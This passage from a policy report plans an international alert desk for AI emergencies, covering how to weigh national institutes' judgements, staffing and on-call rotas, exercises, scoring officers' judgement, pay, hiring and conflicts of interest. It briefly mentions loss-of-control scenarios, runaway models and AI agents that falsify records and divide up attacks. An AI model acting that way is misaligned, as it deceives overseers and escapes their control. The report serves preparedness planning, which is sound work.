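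Banning former employees of developers would leave the desk with very few experts. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and that kind of experience is a large part of the institute's value. Former employees could instead declare their past employers and any shares they hold before an emergency arises, and leave the room when their old company's model is involved.

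### Accepting judgements that rest on secret evidence

Institutes will often know things they can't share. The desk can borrow a rule from METR, which opens its reports with a statement on whether any material it had to leave out was important to its conclusions, as METR did in its pilot with four developers. An institute replying to an alert could answer four short questions:

- Did you examine the original records, or the developer's account of them?
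- Are you leaving anything out?
- Does what you are leaving out make you more worried or less?
- Did anyone outside your institute have the power to change this answer?

An institute can give these answers in a two-minute phone call without revealing any secrets. In the encryption case, other governments would have learned from the first answer whether Britain had checked the discovery or only passed on the claim. An institute might lie, or its government might forbid it to answer even these questions. The desk should then record the opinion as that government's and count it as a single claim.

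Contracts with developers must not give them a veto over an institute's conclusion, though a company may ask the institute to remove a password or details of an unpatched flaw. A veto is tolerable in a voluntary review that takes months, but in an emergency it would let the company under suspicion stop a warning.

### When institutes disagree or refuse

If two independent institutes with the error rates above give opposite answers, the answers cancel out and the probability that the alert is true returns to its initial 2%. If two institutes confirm the alert and one denies it, the probability is 16%, the same as after a single confirmation. A majority vote can therefore be badly misleading, since in this example the alert is probably false even though two of the three institutes confirmed it.

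When institutes disagree, the officer should first ask what each one examined. Often they will have answered different questions, as with o1, or one will have seen records that the other hasn't. An institute that found the stolen file on a server should outweigh two that searched the developer's logs and found nothing. If the institutes still disagree after a fixed time, perhaps two hours, the desk should send both opinions to governments with the reasons for each. It should not average them into "moderate concern", because ministers need to know that the experts disagree.

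When an institute refuses, the officer should ask why, too. Its government may have forbidden it to speak, it may lack the right specialist, or nobody may be on duty. The desk can learn much about the emergency only from the first reason, and even then the government may simply be cautious. The officer should try the next name on the list at once.

A developer's refusal is more serious, because the developer may hold the only complete records. The desk can go to the cloud companies, the victims and the developer's home government, and can ask the European AI Office whether it will use its powers. Some of these steps will take days. In the meantime, the desk can tell contact points what has been reported, which institutes have looked at it, and that the developer has declined to answer.

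## How many people the work needs and how they are kept ready

The alert desk needs more than one person to phone cloud companies, victims and several governments in one night, and it has to arrange for those staff in advance. In October 2024 the IAEA's emergency centre had 29 permanent experts and more than 200 standby staff who had other jobs at the agency, according to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*.

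### Why the IAEA doesn't fill every post at night

The centre operates 24 hours a day, but on most nights that only means someone will answer. The agency keeps people on call in seven roles. It has three response modes, and staff work in the centre around the clock only in full-response mode.

Filling one role continuously takes 8,760 hours a year. If a full-time employee works 1,650 hours after holidays, sickness and training, each role needs 5.3 people and all seven need 37. The total rises to 41 if each person works 1,500 hours and falls to 34 if each works 1,800. The 29 permanent experts would be too few even if they did nothing else, and they also write guidance, review countries' emergency plans and run courses. The IAEA's *Prepared to Respond*, a brochure from about 2020, puts the average number of national professionals trained each year at more than 1,200.

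On-call duty is enough because serious work is rare. The centre responds to about 40 events a year on average. If each event took four specialists six hours, the total would be 960 hours a year, well under one full-time job.

A major accident requires more people because the centre may have to staff each post around the clock for weeks. During the Fukushima accident, it stayed in full-response mode for 54 days. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people per post, each working 40 hours, even if nobody takes holidays. At that rate, 200 trained staff could fill 47 posts, but their normal work would stop.

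Some crises last even longer. On 2 March 2026, during the attacks on Iran, the IAEA (2026) had a dedicated team in the centre collecting information and assessing the risk of a radiological emergency. In June the centre was operating around the clock, and the IAEA had safety and security experts on standby to travel to the region. A new body with a dozen specialists would struggle to keep that up for three months while also reading its ordinary alerts.

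### How much work the alerts would bring

WHO's experience is a better guide to how many alerts an AI desk might have to read. In the busiest of the six weeks from the summer of 2026, WHO picked out 36 signals for detailed assessment. If an AI desk received 36 alerts a week and each took 12 hours of specialists' time, the desk would need 432 hours a week, or nearly 14 full-time people.

Both inputs are guesses, because the 36 comes from a different field and nobody has measured how long an AI alert takes. The table shows how many full-time specialists the desk would need under other assumptions, again at 1,650 hours a year each.

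| Alerts a week | 4 hours each | 12 hours each | 24 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 36 | 4.5 | 13.6 | 27.2 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 37.8 | 75.6 |

Alerts also come in bunches. WHO averaged 26 signals a week over the six weeks, which at 12 hours each would keep about ten people busy. In a week with 36 alerts, those ten people would end the week with ten alerts, or 120 hours of work, still to do. That is acceptable if the duty officer has correctly picked the ten that can wait.

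Alerts that average 12 hours each can also vary widely. Thirty alerts that take two hours each and six that take 62 hours each add up to the same 432 hours. The six long alerts need several specialists at once, and a real emergency could take far longer. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack after it had ended. At eight hours a day each, that is 144 hours of work, as much as 12 average alerts.

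AI models could reduce the reading time, but they are less help with getting a message approved. Hamblion estimates that 10 to 50 people help to produce and clear a WHO outbreak notice. A desk with 20 employees could not work that way, so it would have to let the duty officer and one specialist approve a first warning together.

### Six roles for an AI desk

An AI desk would need a different mix of skills from the IAEA's. These six roles would cover the four example emergencies.

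| Role | Work in the first hours | Reason to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Calls the sender back, looks up the severity class, wakes the others | Someone has to take charge before anyone knows what kind of emergency it is |
| Model evaluation | Finds out which version is involved and what earlier tests found | The severity of a theft depends on what the model can do |
| Cybersecurity | Reads logs, compares victims' records, writes advice on blocking an attack | Break-ins are central to both thefts and cyberattacks, and a runaway model may cause them too |
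| Biosecurity | Judges whether an AI's advice would really help someone make or spread a pathogen | A computer specialist could not tell a dangerous answer from a useless one |
| Computing infrastructure | Works out where a model could be running and which company can disconnect it | Stopping copies depends on reaching the right data-centre operator |
| Communication with governments | Calls contact points, drafts warnings, records disagreements | Specialists can't examine evidence while ministries are phoning them |

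The desk would rarely need the biosecurity specialist and could probably share a rota for that role with WHO or a national health agency. It should not share the cybersecurity role, because the people who normally do that work will be busy defending their own networks during a large attack.

Filling all six roles around the clock would take 32 people. It would be cheaper to staff only the duty officer's role around the clock and keep the other five on call. A 40-hour office week covers 24% of all hours, so if alerts arrive at random, about 27 of the 36 alerts each week would come when the office was closed. A duty officer at home would be called almost four times a day, counting weekends. The desk would therefore need five or six duty officers working shifts. If it received only five alerts a week, an on-call duty officer would be enough.

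On-call duty sets a minimum size for the specialist staff, however few alerts arrive. With five roles to cover and 14 specialists, each person would be on call more than one week in three. Most people could not keep that up for years. Ten alerts a week would create enough work for only four specialists, too few to cover the five roles.

A rota of one week in six would need 30 specialists, about twice as many as the ordinary workload would keep busy. The secretariat could sensibly employ about 14 and find the other 16 elsewhere. Six duty officers and perhaps five people to maintain contact lists and run exercises would bring the permanent staff to about 25, close to the IAEA's 29.

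### Where extra people could come from

The ten specialists in the earlier example, investigating attacks in three countries, could all work through the first day, but then they would have to sleep. On 12-hour shifts only five would be working at any time, so reading the victims' logs by hand would take about 28 hours instead of 14. After a few days they would need normal working weeks, and keeping five posts filled around the clock would then take 21 people.

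The IAEA can draw responders from its own specialists in reactor safety, radiation protection and nuclear security, whose regular jobs keep their knowledge current. They know the agency's procedures and one another, and their managers can release them the same day. A new AI organization with 50 employees could not supply 200 responders from its own staff, even if it trained everyone.

The secretariat would have to borrow surge staff from national institutes, universities, security companies and former employees of AI developers. The IAEA also borrows people through its assistance network, RANET, where 33 countries had registered by about 2020. That works well for a nuclear accident because most of the world's nuclear experts are in countries that have no emergency of their own. But a cyberattack by AI agents might hit 20 countries on the same night. Each country's institute would then want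 to keep its best people at home, so surge staff would be hardest to borrow during the emergencies that required them most.

The desk should therefore list many more people than it needs. If employers release only half of those listed, the desk needs 42 names to get 21 people. If fifteen of the 42 came from one institute, that institute's government could remove them all with a single decision. University researchers and recently retired staff would be safer choices, as long as they keep up with current models.

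Surge staff also need working accounts, security checks and a contract that takes effect with one phone call. If the desk has to arrange these during an emergency, it may not get its extra people until the fourth day.

### Training people who rarely see an emergency

Most of the IAEA's responders will never face another accident like Fukushima, so the rules of its Incident and Emergency System require them to complete classroom lessons, hands-on training and full-scale exercises every year. The centre also runs four full-response exercises a year for its own staff. If each had room for 50 people, all 200 responders could take part once a year.

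An AI desk could use the same three kinds of training, but would need them more than once a year. A specialist who last used the desk's tools 11 months ago may find that the models, log formats and developers' night-time phone numbers have all changed. A half-day refresher every three months would be reasonable, and anyone who missed two in a row could come off the rota until they caught up.

The people who send alerts need training as well. The IAEA offers a five-day course for staff at national contact points on notifying, reporting and asking for help. Staff at AI contact points could spend an afternoon filling in the form for an invented theft, which would prevent many misunderstandings that the desk would otherwise have to clear up by phone.

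### What ConvEx-2 and ConvEx-3 test

The IAEA also holds about ten exercises a year with governments, at three levels. The first level, ConvEx-1, tests whether contact points answer. The next two test whether countries and organizations can act on the information they receive.

In ConvEx-2 exercises, participants practise parts of the response. The IAEA's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness* reports that 62 countries and international organizations took part in one of them, ConvEx-2c, on 3 October 2023. Romania wrote the scenario and played the country where the simulated accident happened.

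Romania also hosted the latest ConvEx-3, the highest level of exercise, on 24 and 25 June 2025. The exercise simulated a severe accident at the country's Cernavodă power plant with a large release of radioactive material. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organizations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures with Romania's response. The organizers added cyber threats and physical security problems to the scenario and used an expanded social media simulator to test how officials informed the public. Teams from seven countries practised monitoring radiation from the air and on the ground.

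A 36-hour drill is useful because the alert team has to hand over to a second shift, and a fact that nobody wrote down may be lost. In a two-hour drill, the same team can keep everything in their heads.

Other organizations, including WHO (2025) and the NEA, the OECD's nuclear energy agency, used the exercise to test their own part of the response. The NEA's task was to survey what governments outside the accident country decided and recommended. This is sensible to practise because American and Japanese evacuation advice conflicted after Fukushima. Someone at an AI desk could do the same, so that a government about to disconnect a cloud service would know whether its neighbours were doing so too.

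The participants' performance is harder to judge. The IAEA announced on the final day that the exercise had concluded successfully, but its announcement included no response times or count of wrong decisions. The agency scheduled a technical meeting for 9 and 10 December 2025, more than five months later, to evaluate the exercise. High attendance shows that governments take the exercises seriously, though it has not grown since 2017, when ConvEx-3 drew 83 member states and 11 international organizations.

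Reactors change slowly enough that lessons are still useful six months later. An AI desk would need to circulate its main findings within a week or two, while participants remember why they made each decision and before developers replace the models involved.

### Exercises for AI emergencies

Few governments routinely practise AI emergencies together. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for joint exercises and related cooperation in only seven of 24 countries. ConvEx-3, a nuclear emergency exercise, used cyber threats to test a nuclear response, and officials who did well in it would not necessarily know what to do if an AI model's weights were stolen.

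The scenarios need to be chosen carefully, because people prepare for whatever they rehearse. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios once used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency involved terrorism, which skewed the agency's view of which abilities it needed. To avoid this, the researchers describe each scenario by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and write one scenario for every combination, which gives eight for each type of emergency.

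With four types of emergency, an AI desk would have 32 scenarios. At four full exercises a year, working through them would take eight years. A weekly one-hour drill with two or three officers would cover them in eight months, and the desk could save the full exercises for the scenarios that went badly in the drills.

Loss-of-control emergencies probably need more full exercises than any other kind. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found loss-of-control scenarios in which governments had no substitute for 12 of the 13 abilities rated, so a gap in any one of those 12 could make the response fail. Biological scenarios had few abilities that lacked a substitute. A desk can therefore practise parts of a biological response separately, but for loss of control it needs to test the whole chain, from the first alert to the cloud company shutting down the model.

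Real cases make good exercises once the facts are known. Trainers could change the names in the Hugging Face break-in, give officers only what the victim published on 16 July, and see whether anyone asks developers about their own test systems. Trainers could then reveal the full facts, so that officers who looked only for a criminal gang learn to consider test systems too.

### Measuring the desk's judgement

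Time to decision is the easiest thing to measure. The desk should log when an alert arrived, when someone called the sender, when the officer chose a severity class and when the first warning went out. It should report the slowest times as well as the median, because the slowest case may have been the emergency. If officers decide nine alerts in 20 minutes each and a tenth in nine hours, the median is still 20 minutes.

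A target for speed alone would encourage careless decisions, so the desk also has to count its errors. It learns of false alarms fairly soon, when the developer or an institute shows that nothing happened. The desk should count false alarms separately for each kind of response, because the consequences differ so much.

Misses are much harder to count, because a wrongly dismissed alert looks like any other closed case. When a developer discloses an old incident, as Anthropic did in September 2026 with a break-in from January, the desk can check its closed cases for an alert about it. If the desk received one and closed the case, that was an error of judgement. If nobody told the desk, the fault lies in the reporting rules, and more training for officers would not help.

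Invented alerts give a quicker answer, but it takes many of them to show that officers rarely miss an emergency. An officer who recognizes 20 invented emergencies in a row could still be missing up to 14% of them. It would take 59 in a row to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. At one invented emergency a week, testing the desk as a whole would take more than a year, and testing each officer individually would take far too long.

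The desk can learn more from each test if officers give a probability that the event is real. Trainers can then score each answer by squaring the difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event was real and 0 if it wasn't. A lower average score is better. An officer who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event was real and 0.64 if it wasn't.

This score can mislead trainers who use it only on ordinary alerts. If one alert in 50 is real, an officer who says "2%" every time will average about 0.02, which looks excellent even though they have never recognized an emergency. In a test where half the invented alerts are real, the same officer would average 0.48, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

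**Unannounced tests** are the only way to learn how the desk performs at 3 a.m. on a public holiday. An exercise with 75 countries has to be scheduled in advance, so people arrive rested and expecting an accident. For a surprise test, someone outside the desk, perhaps a national institute, could write the alert and send it through a real contact point that has agreed to help. A controller should watch the test, stop any warning before it reaches governments that aren't taking part, and end the test at once if a real emergency begins.

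If officers see 50 convincing tests and two real emergencies a year, they will guess that the next frightening message is a test, and they will usually be right. The controller should therefore reveal a test only after the officer has made the calls and chosen a severity class. If an officer skips a call because "it was obviously a drill", the desk should treat that as a missed emergency.

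## Recruiting technical staff and keeping them

An alert desk would employ about 14 specialists and would compete with AI developers and national institutes to hire them. Developers pay far more than an international organization can. But the United Nations pays better than many candidates probably realize, and a desk could lose as many good people to slow hiring, limits on length of service and budget cuts as to higher pay elsewhere.

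### What a mid-career specialist would take home

The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) sets pay for professional staff at the UN and at agencies such as the IAEA. Someone with at least seven years' experience can expect to enter at about grade P-4. From January 2026, ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* gives a starting net salary of $86,027 a year at P-4 and $103,165 at P-5, the next grade up.

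Staff also receive a post adjustment, a supplement that depends on the cost of living where they work. The IAEA's *Information Technology Security Officer(P4)*, a 2026 advertisement for a job in Vienna, lists a supplement of $48,433, which brings the total to $134,460, tax-free.

The scale also lists a "gross" salary of $109,324 for the same job, from which the UN deducts "staff assessment", an internal tax of 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000 and 30% on the remaining $9,324. This leaves $86,027. A candidate who compares either base figure with a company's pre-tax offer will think the UN job pays much less than it does.

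Suppose an unmarried security engineer with eight years' experience is choosing between the jobs below. The estimates assume that a pound is worth $1.35 and that the engineer pays ordinary British or Californian taxes. They leave out pension contributions and health insurance.

| Job | Advertised or assumed pay | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, P-4, Vienna | $134,460, tax-free | $134,460 |
| UK AI Security Institute, Level 5, London | £110,000 | About $98,000 |
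| UK AI Security Institute, Level 7, London | £145,000 | About $120,000 |
| AI developer, San Francisco | $400,000 (assumed) | About $240,000, plus shares |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026. Level 7 is the top of the advertised range. To match the Vienna job, a London employer would have to offer about £166,000 before tax, £21,000 more than Level 7 pays.

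The comparison depends partly on exchange rates and prices. IAEA's *Emergency Preparedness Officer (Standards)(P4)*, which was open in June 2026 but seems to use older figures, gives a total of $118,541, still well above Level 5. The IAEA also offers a rental subsidy, help with school fees and six weeks' leave, so the package is worth most to people who move abroad with children. The British institute's pension is also generous, at 28.97% of base salary.

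The EU AI Office has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents. Their basic pay starts at roughly €4,000 to €5,000 a month before allowances, and they pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. This pay is low for such a competitive job market, since engineers who qualify could also work for an AI developer in London, Paris or Zurich.

No plausible UN pay rise would match what AI developers offer. Anthropic and OpenAI often advertised research engineering jobs in 2025 at about $300,000 to $450,000. On salary alone, an engineer at one of these companies in San Francisco takes home 1.8 times as much as one at the UN in Vienna, and the company shares may be worth more than the salary.

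The pay gap will probably widen. The ICSC decided in July 2026 to freeze net pay in New York while it studies how salaries are set, according to FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026). FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, says New York is the base for pay elsewhere. The study runs until July 2028. If other employers raise pay by 3% a year, frozen UN pay would fall by almost 6% relative to theirs over two years.

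### Months to fill a post

The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits how UN bodies run themselves, found that the IAEA was extremely slow to hire (JIU, 2012). In 2008 the agency took 18 weeks to write a vacancy notice and another 45 to get from advertisement to an approved appointment. By 2011 it had cut the total from 63 weeks to 38, against a target of 23. The successful candidate might then have to give three months' notice and move to Austria.

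The OPCW hires more quickly. It reported a "time to hire" of 72 working days in 2024, or a little over 14 weeks, down from 82 days in 2022 (OPCW, 2025). It met its 2024 target only after raising that target from 60 days to 75.

Even 14 weeks is a long time for an engineer with another offer that expires within days. If a desk took 38 weeks to hire someone, developers might by then have replaced the models that the job description covered.

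In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts were empty, up from 144 two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed recruitment. Over those two years, 249 people left and 175 joined. A lack of applicants wasn't the main cause of the vacancies, as the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy. At the same 15% vacancy rate, an AI desk of 25 would have about four empty posts, possibly including that of its only biosecurity specialist.

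Narrow requirements can also slow hiring. The emergency preparedness job requires a master's degree and seven years' relevant experience, including three developing safety standards or guidance. The IAEA reopened the vacancy in 2026. A similar rule for testing large language models would exclude almost everyone, because hardly anyone did that work seven years ago. The British institute instead requires hands-on research with such models and tests candidates' technical skills. It hires at every level from junior to principal, which suits a field where very good testers may be young.

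### Nationality and security clearance

The IAEA's founding statute puts competence first in recruitment, but also requires "due regard" for each country's financial contributions and for wide geographical representation. In June 2025 the agency calculated that the Far East had 52 fewer staff than its share of the budget implied, and North America 31 fewer. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) put these shortfalls at 12 and 27 for 2011, and recruitment trips have not closed them.

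An AI desk would probably have the opposite problem. If it hired purely on experience, it could end up with mostly American and Chinese specialists, and other governments might then doubt its judgement on an American or Chinese model. But 14 posts are too few to represent every country. Even the IAEA, with 1,136 regular professional staff, employs nobody in such posts from 72 of its 180 member states.

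Geographical targets would make more sense for the whole secretariat, including the duty officers, than for each specialist team. The desk could also pay for able people from other regions to train at a national institute before they apply. Advertising alone wouldn't achieve much. The IAEA received applications from 118 of its 122 developing member states, but about 90% of those applications came from 44 states.

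Security clearance is a harder obstacle because only national governments grant it. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But the two lower levels of vetting usually require people to have lived in Britain for at least two of the most recent years, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who recently moved to Britain from Nairobi could test models at the institute but couldn't soon read the most secret reports about them.

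An international desk can't issue clearances that every government will accept. If the US government briefed only the American on the team, that person would have relevant information but couldn't share it with the duty officer. The desk should therefore plan to work without classified material. Its own background checks would still matter, because staff would handle developers' logs and whistleblowers' names.

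### Why experts have to leave after seven years

The IAEA and the OPCW employ most professional staff for no more than seven years. When the JIU studied the IAEA, the normal limit there was five years, with a two-year extension in exceptional cases. The Director General can keep some people until retirement. The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation" and exempts very few professionals from the limit, such as language staff.

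Governments have good reasons to want regular staff turnover. New recruits bring recent experience from laboratories and power plants, and those who leave take what they have learned back to their own countries. Turnover also lets the organization recruit more women and people from under-represented countries, change its mix of skills, and replace staff who perform badly.

A firm limit on length of service also helps legally, because staff can't then reasonably expect their contracts to be renewed beyond it. *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, recounts how IAEA staff appealed in the 1990s when the agency did not renew their contracts. In several cases the tribunal found that after about seven years of renewals, employees could reasonably expect another one.

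The IAEA even expected rotation to save money. It estimated that employing two people for seven years each, instead of one for fourteen, would cost an extra €74,000 but save €150,000. The net saving is €76,000, or about €5,400 a year. That is small compared with the loss of someone who would have recognized a badly worded alert at once.

In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors reached the end of their service, including 21 inspection team leaders, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The pandemic had also given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain experience, so some of those next in line were less ready than usual.

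That year OPCW members acknowledged that the limit might make it harder for the secretariat to do its job (OPCW, 2023). They then let the Director-General extend the service of up to ten people, one year at a time, for at most three years. They couldn't agree on rehiring former staff more generally. According to OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), some countries feared that rehiring would further disadvantage under-represented regions, because former staff would compete for posts with new applicants from those regions.

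OPCW members settled that argument in March 2025. OPCW (2025) allows former staff to fill up to 20 posts at a time, normally after three years away, and each person can return only once. Under a separate scheme, rehired inspectors may serve up to three more years and fill at most a fifth of inspector posts. Members first approved that scheme in 2014 and have renewed it four times, always as an exception. The need for an exception for more than a decade suggests that the limit on length of service is too strict for inspectors.

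The evidence from the IAEA is more mixed. In 2011 fewer than 34 professionals, under 3.6% of the total, left because of rotation. One reason is that about 40% had long-term appointments. That share was 54% among the staff who inspect nuclear material, but only 18% in a group of departments that included nuclear safety and security, where the emergency centre is. Most staff who answered the JIU's survey opposed the rotation policy or wanted it reformed, but most officials and government representatives the JIU's inspectors met wanted to keep it.

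The JIU's main complaint was about fairness. It heard of a case where the agency needed two equally competent people but the quota allowed only one, and managers gave no convincing reason for their choice. VCDNP also argues that strict rotation can weaken inspectors' independence from national interests. An inspector who will need a job at home in two years may not want to upset the government there.

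A seven-year limit on service would do less harm to technical knowledge at an AI desk than it does at the OPCW, because much of that knowledge would be out of date by then anyway. It would do more harm to the staff's other knowledge, such as what an officer learns from six years of dealing with a ministry about which officials answer at night and which ones exaggerate.

With 25 staff and a strict limit, three or four people would leave every year, and average experience would be about three and a half years. If a new desk hired everyone in its first year, they would all reach the limit together. It could avoid this by giving the first recruits terms of three, five and seven years. It would also know each departure date in advance, so it could start looking for a replacement nine months before.

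Goldschmidt (2010), a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, proposed letting staff choose, after a year's probation, an open-ended contract that the agency could end at any time with an agreed period of notice. That would suit duty officers well. But it works only if managers are willing to dismiss people, and VCDNP found that documenting poor performance wasn't the norm at the IAEA. A seven-year limit with generous, published exceptions may be more realistic.

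### What WHO lost when its money ran short

WHO's experience since 2025 shows how quickly a budget cut can remove expertise. The United States, then WHO's largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. In November 2025, WHO expected that by June 2026 it would have 2,371 fewer posts than the 9,401 it had at the start of 2025.

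That is a quarter of the workforce in about 18 months, cut too suddenly for anyone to hand over their contacts. A strict seven-year limit would remove about 21% in the same time, but the organization would replace those people and know in advance who was leaving.

Some of the damage was to disease surveillance. A worldwide network of more than 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella depended entirely on American money, about $8 million a year, and in March 2025 WHO warned that the network might have to close. When WHO surveyed 108 of its country offices that spring, about 70% reported disruption to emergency preparedness and response. Much of that disruption came from cuts in other foreign aid rather than WHO's own losses.

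The core of WHO's warning system kept working. In the summer of 2026, WHO was still screening the full volume of news and running the response to the Bundibugyo outbreak, though it is impossible to tell from its published counts whether a smaller staff missed more.

Other UN bodies besides WHO also cut jobs in 2025, and FICSA puts the savings across the UN system at more than $1 billion. The IAEA has had little or no real budget growth for decades, and its Director General warned in 2019 that further cuts would mean fewer inspectors.

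An AI desk would be much smaller, so its funding would be cheap to protect. If each of 25 employees cost $200,000 a year, including benefits, a two-year reserve would be $10 million. Compulsory contributions from all member governments could also fund these posts. If one country instead paid 40% of the salaries voluntarily and then stopped, the desk would lose ten people and could no longer fill its shifts.

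### Higher pay, short contracts and borrowed experts

The British institute pays above civil service salaries by adding a technical allowance. At Level 5, a base salary of £61,620 comes with an allowance of £43,380 to £53,380. The allowance doesn't count towards the employer's pension contribution, which keeps the long-term cost down.

An AI secretariat could do the same if its founders kept it outside the UN pay system or won an exemption. An annual allowance of $100,000 for each of 14 specialists would cost $1.4 million a year. It would help recruit people who are tempted by the work but have a mortgage in London. However, a duty officer working the same night for half the money may resent the difference and leave. Paying the allowance to anyone on the emergency rota who passes a technical test would be fairer than tying it to a job title.

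**Short fellowships** bring in people who wouldn't sign up for seven years. The closest UN equivalent is the Junior Professional Officer, a young specialist whose government pays for the post. *JPO Associate HR Policy Officer* (2026), an advertisement from Germany's employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, offers two years at the IAEA with a possible third. Sixteen countries have such arrangements with the IAEA, and they paid for 57 officers between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

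These officers are useful but junior, and countries that can't afford to sponsor anyone get fewer places. An AI desk would also benefit from fellowships for experienced researchers, which shouldn't be too short. If a fellow spends the first three months learning the job and the last month handing it over, a one-year fellowship provides eight months of full work and a two-year fellowship provides twenty.

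Governments also lend the IAEA "cost-free experts", whose salaries they pay. The lending government tends to choose both the expert and the subject they work on, and it may stop paying when its priorities change. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* acknowledges that improvements to the agency's inspection work increasingly depend on voluntary funding and in-kind help. But the agency's statute requires it to pay for the inspections themselves from the regular budget, to keep them neutral.

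An AI desk should divide its work the same way. Experts on loan could build software, write test scenarios and train contact points. The secretariat should itself employ the officer who sets an alert's severity and the specialist who approves the first warning.

Developers could also lend engineers, who would know more about current models than anyone else. But these engineers would have a conflict of interest when an alert concerned their own employer. An alert about a rival would be nearly as bad, because the engineer might read the rival's confidential logs and then return to their employer. Developers' staff are therefore best used for training and exercises. During a real emergency, the desk can phone them at their own companies, where everyone knows whom they work for.

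A reserve list costs very little. According to its emergency preparedness job advertisement, the IAEA may use the selection to create a roster of approved candidates for similar jobs. If an AI desk interviewed eight good people for two posts, it could keep the other six on file and offer one of them the next vacancy within days. Engineers find other jobs quickly, though, so staff would have to call everyone on the list every few months to check who is still available.

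Consultants can be hired faster still. The IAEA had 280 of them in June 2025, and it values them partly because they are often available at short notice. It recently strengthened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts. An AI desk would also need strong terms, since independent AI consultants are likely to work for AI developers too.

Opening offices near AI research centres would let the secretariat recruit people who won't move to Geneva or Vienna. The post adjustment in the United Kingdom was 79% of net base salary in April 2026, according to the ICSC, so a new P-4 specialist there would earn about $154,000 a year, roughly $19,500 more than in Vienna. Employing ten specialists there instead of in Vienna would add about $195,000 a year.

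Small offices in San Francisco, London and Singapore would also be about eight hours apart, so each could cover part of the day and nobody would have to work nights. But staff in San Francisco would mix socially with developers' employees and might find it awkward to doubt them. Splitting 14 specialists among three cities would leave four or five in each, too few to cover all five specialist roles. Starting with two offices would probably be better.

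### Shares, old employers and lending governments

Former employees of AI developers often keep shares in the company. Suppose a specialist holds $2 million in shares and an alert about a stolen model would cut their value by 20%. Issuing the alert would cost the specialist $400,000, almost three years' pay at the Vienna rate. Most people would try to be honest, but they might ask for one more piece of evidence before alerting the other governments.

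Declaring the shares doesn't remove the incentive, and neither does a blind trust, in which someone else manages the money, if the specialist knows the trust still holds them. Shares in a rival are a problem too, because the rival may gain from the alert. The cleanest rule is that nobody joins the rota while holding shares or options in a leading developer. This will put some candidates off, and shares in private companies can be hard to sell, so the desk could give new staff six months to sell and keep them on training and research until they do.

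Past employment needs a milder rule, such as having people step aside when an alert involves their old company. On a small team, this would happen often. If four of 14 specialists used to work for the same developer and two are on call at random, there is a 51% chance that at least one would have to step aside from an alert about that developer. The rota should pair people with different employment backgrounds, and someone should check the pairings every week.

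Conflicts of interest from future jobs are harder to manage than those from past jobs. A seven-year limit means everyone on the desk will eventually need another job, and many of the best-paid ones will be at the companies they investigate. An unpaid ban on joining a developer would discourage applicants. Paying departing staff half their salary during a six-month ban would cost about $34,000 for each P-4 specialist. If two specialists leave each year, the total would be less than $70,000 a year, a low price for some assurance that nobody was negotiating a salary with a company while assessing its logs.

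Experts on loan from a government depend on it for their next promotion. IAEA staff may not take instructions from any outside authority, and a lent expert could promise the same, but that promise would be hard to keep if an alert concerned a company that the expert's minister had praised. The expert should not handle alerts about the lending country or its developers, or be the only person to read any set of records.

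The government could also help keep the expert independent by paying the secretariat in advance for the whole term and agreeing not to influence the expert's work or recall the expert during an emergency. Some governments would refuse those terms, but the desk should still accept their experts for training and software, where divided loyalty can do less harm.

### Keeping skills current

Some of an AI specialist's knowledge goes out of date quickly. A tester who stopped practising in December 2024, when the institutes published their results for o1, would have been poorly prepared for the Hugging Face break-in 19 months later. They would still understand networks and passwords, but would know little about how groups of agents behave, falsify records or divide up an attack.

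It is reasonable to assume that knowledge of particular models and testing tools needs refreshing every few months, while knowledge of computer security and biology stays useful for years. The desk should therefore give most research time to its model evaluators. The duty officers need a short briefing whenever a developer releases a major model.

The British institute offers its staff five days off a year for learning, plus money for courses and conferences. That is enough for them because testing new models is their normal job. A specialist on an alert desk might spend months reading reports of incidents that turn out to be minor, and would need far more practice. The IAEA spends too little on training to be a good example. Its training budget in 2010 was 0.38% of its regular budget, when many UN bodies spent about 1%.

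One day a week for research would be a sensible minimum. If the alerts require the equivalent of 13.6 full-time specialists, the desk would need 17 people to give each of them a fifth of the week for research. The three extra people could join the on-call rota, so the secretariat would have to find fewer specialists elsewhere.

Longer breaks would help as well. VCDNP recommends sabbaticals for IAEA inspectors and formal agreements with national nuclear facilities to host them. An AI specialist could spend three months at a national institute every two years, an eighth of their working time. They would test models that the desk can't access and come back knowing whom to call. A placement at a developer would teach them even more, but it would raise the same worries about future jobs as a secondment from a developer to the desk.

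Staff can do little with their research time unless they have models to test. Besides the open-weight model it keeps for reading logs, the desk needs at least paid accounts with every leading developer from the day a model comes out, and enough computing power to run thousands of tests. It should also ask developers to keep older versions available, because an alert may concern a model that customers no longer use. Access to unreleased models would be even better, but developers would want the desk to have strong security first.

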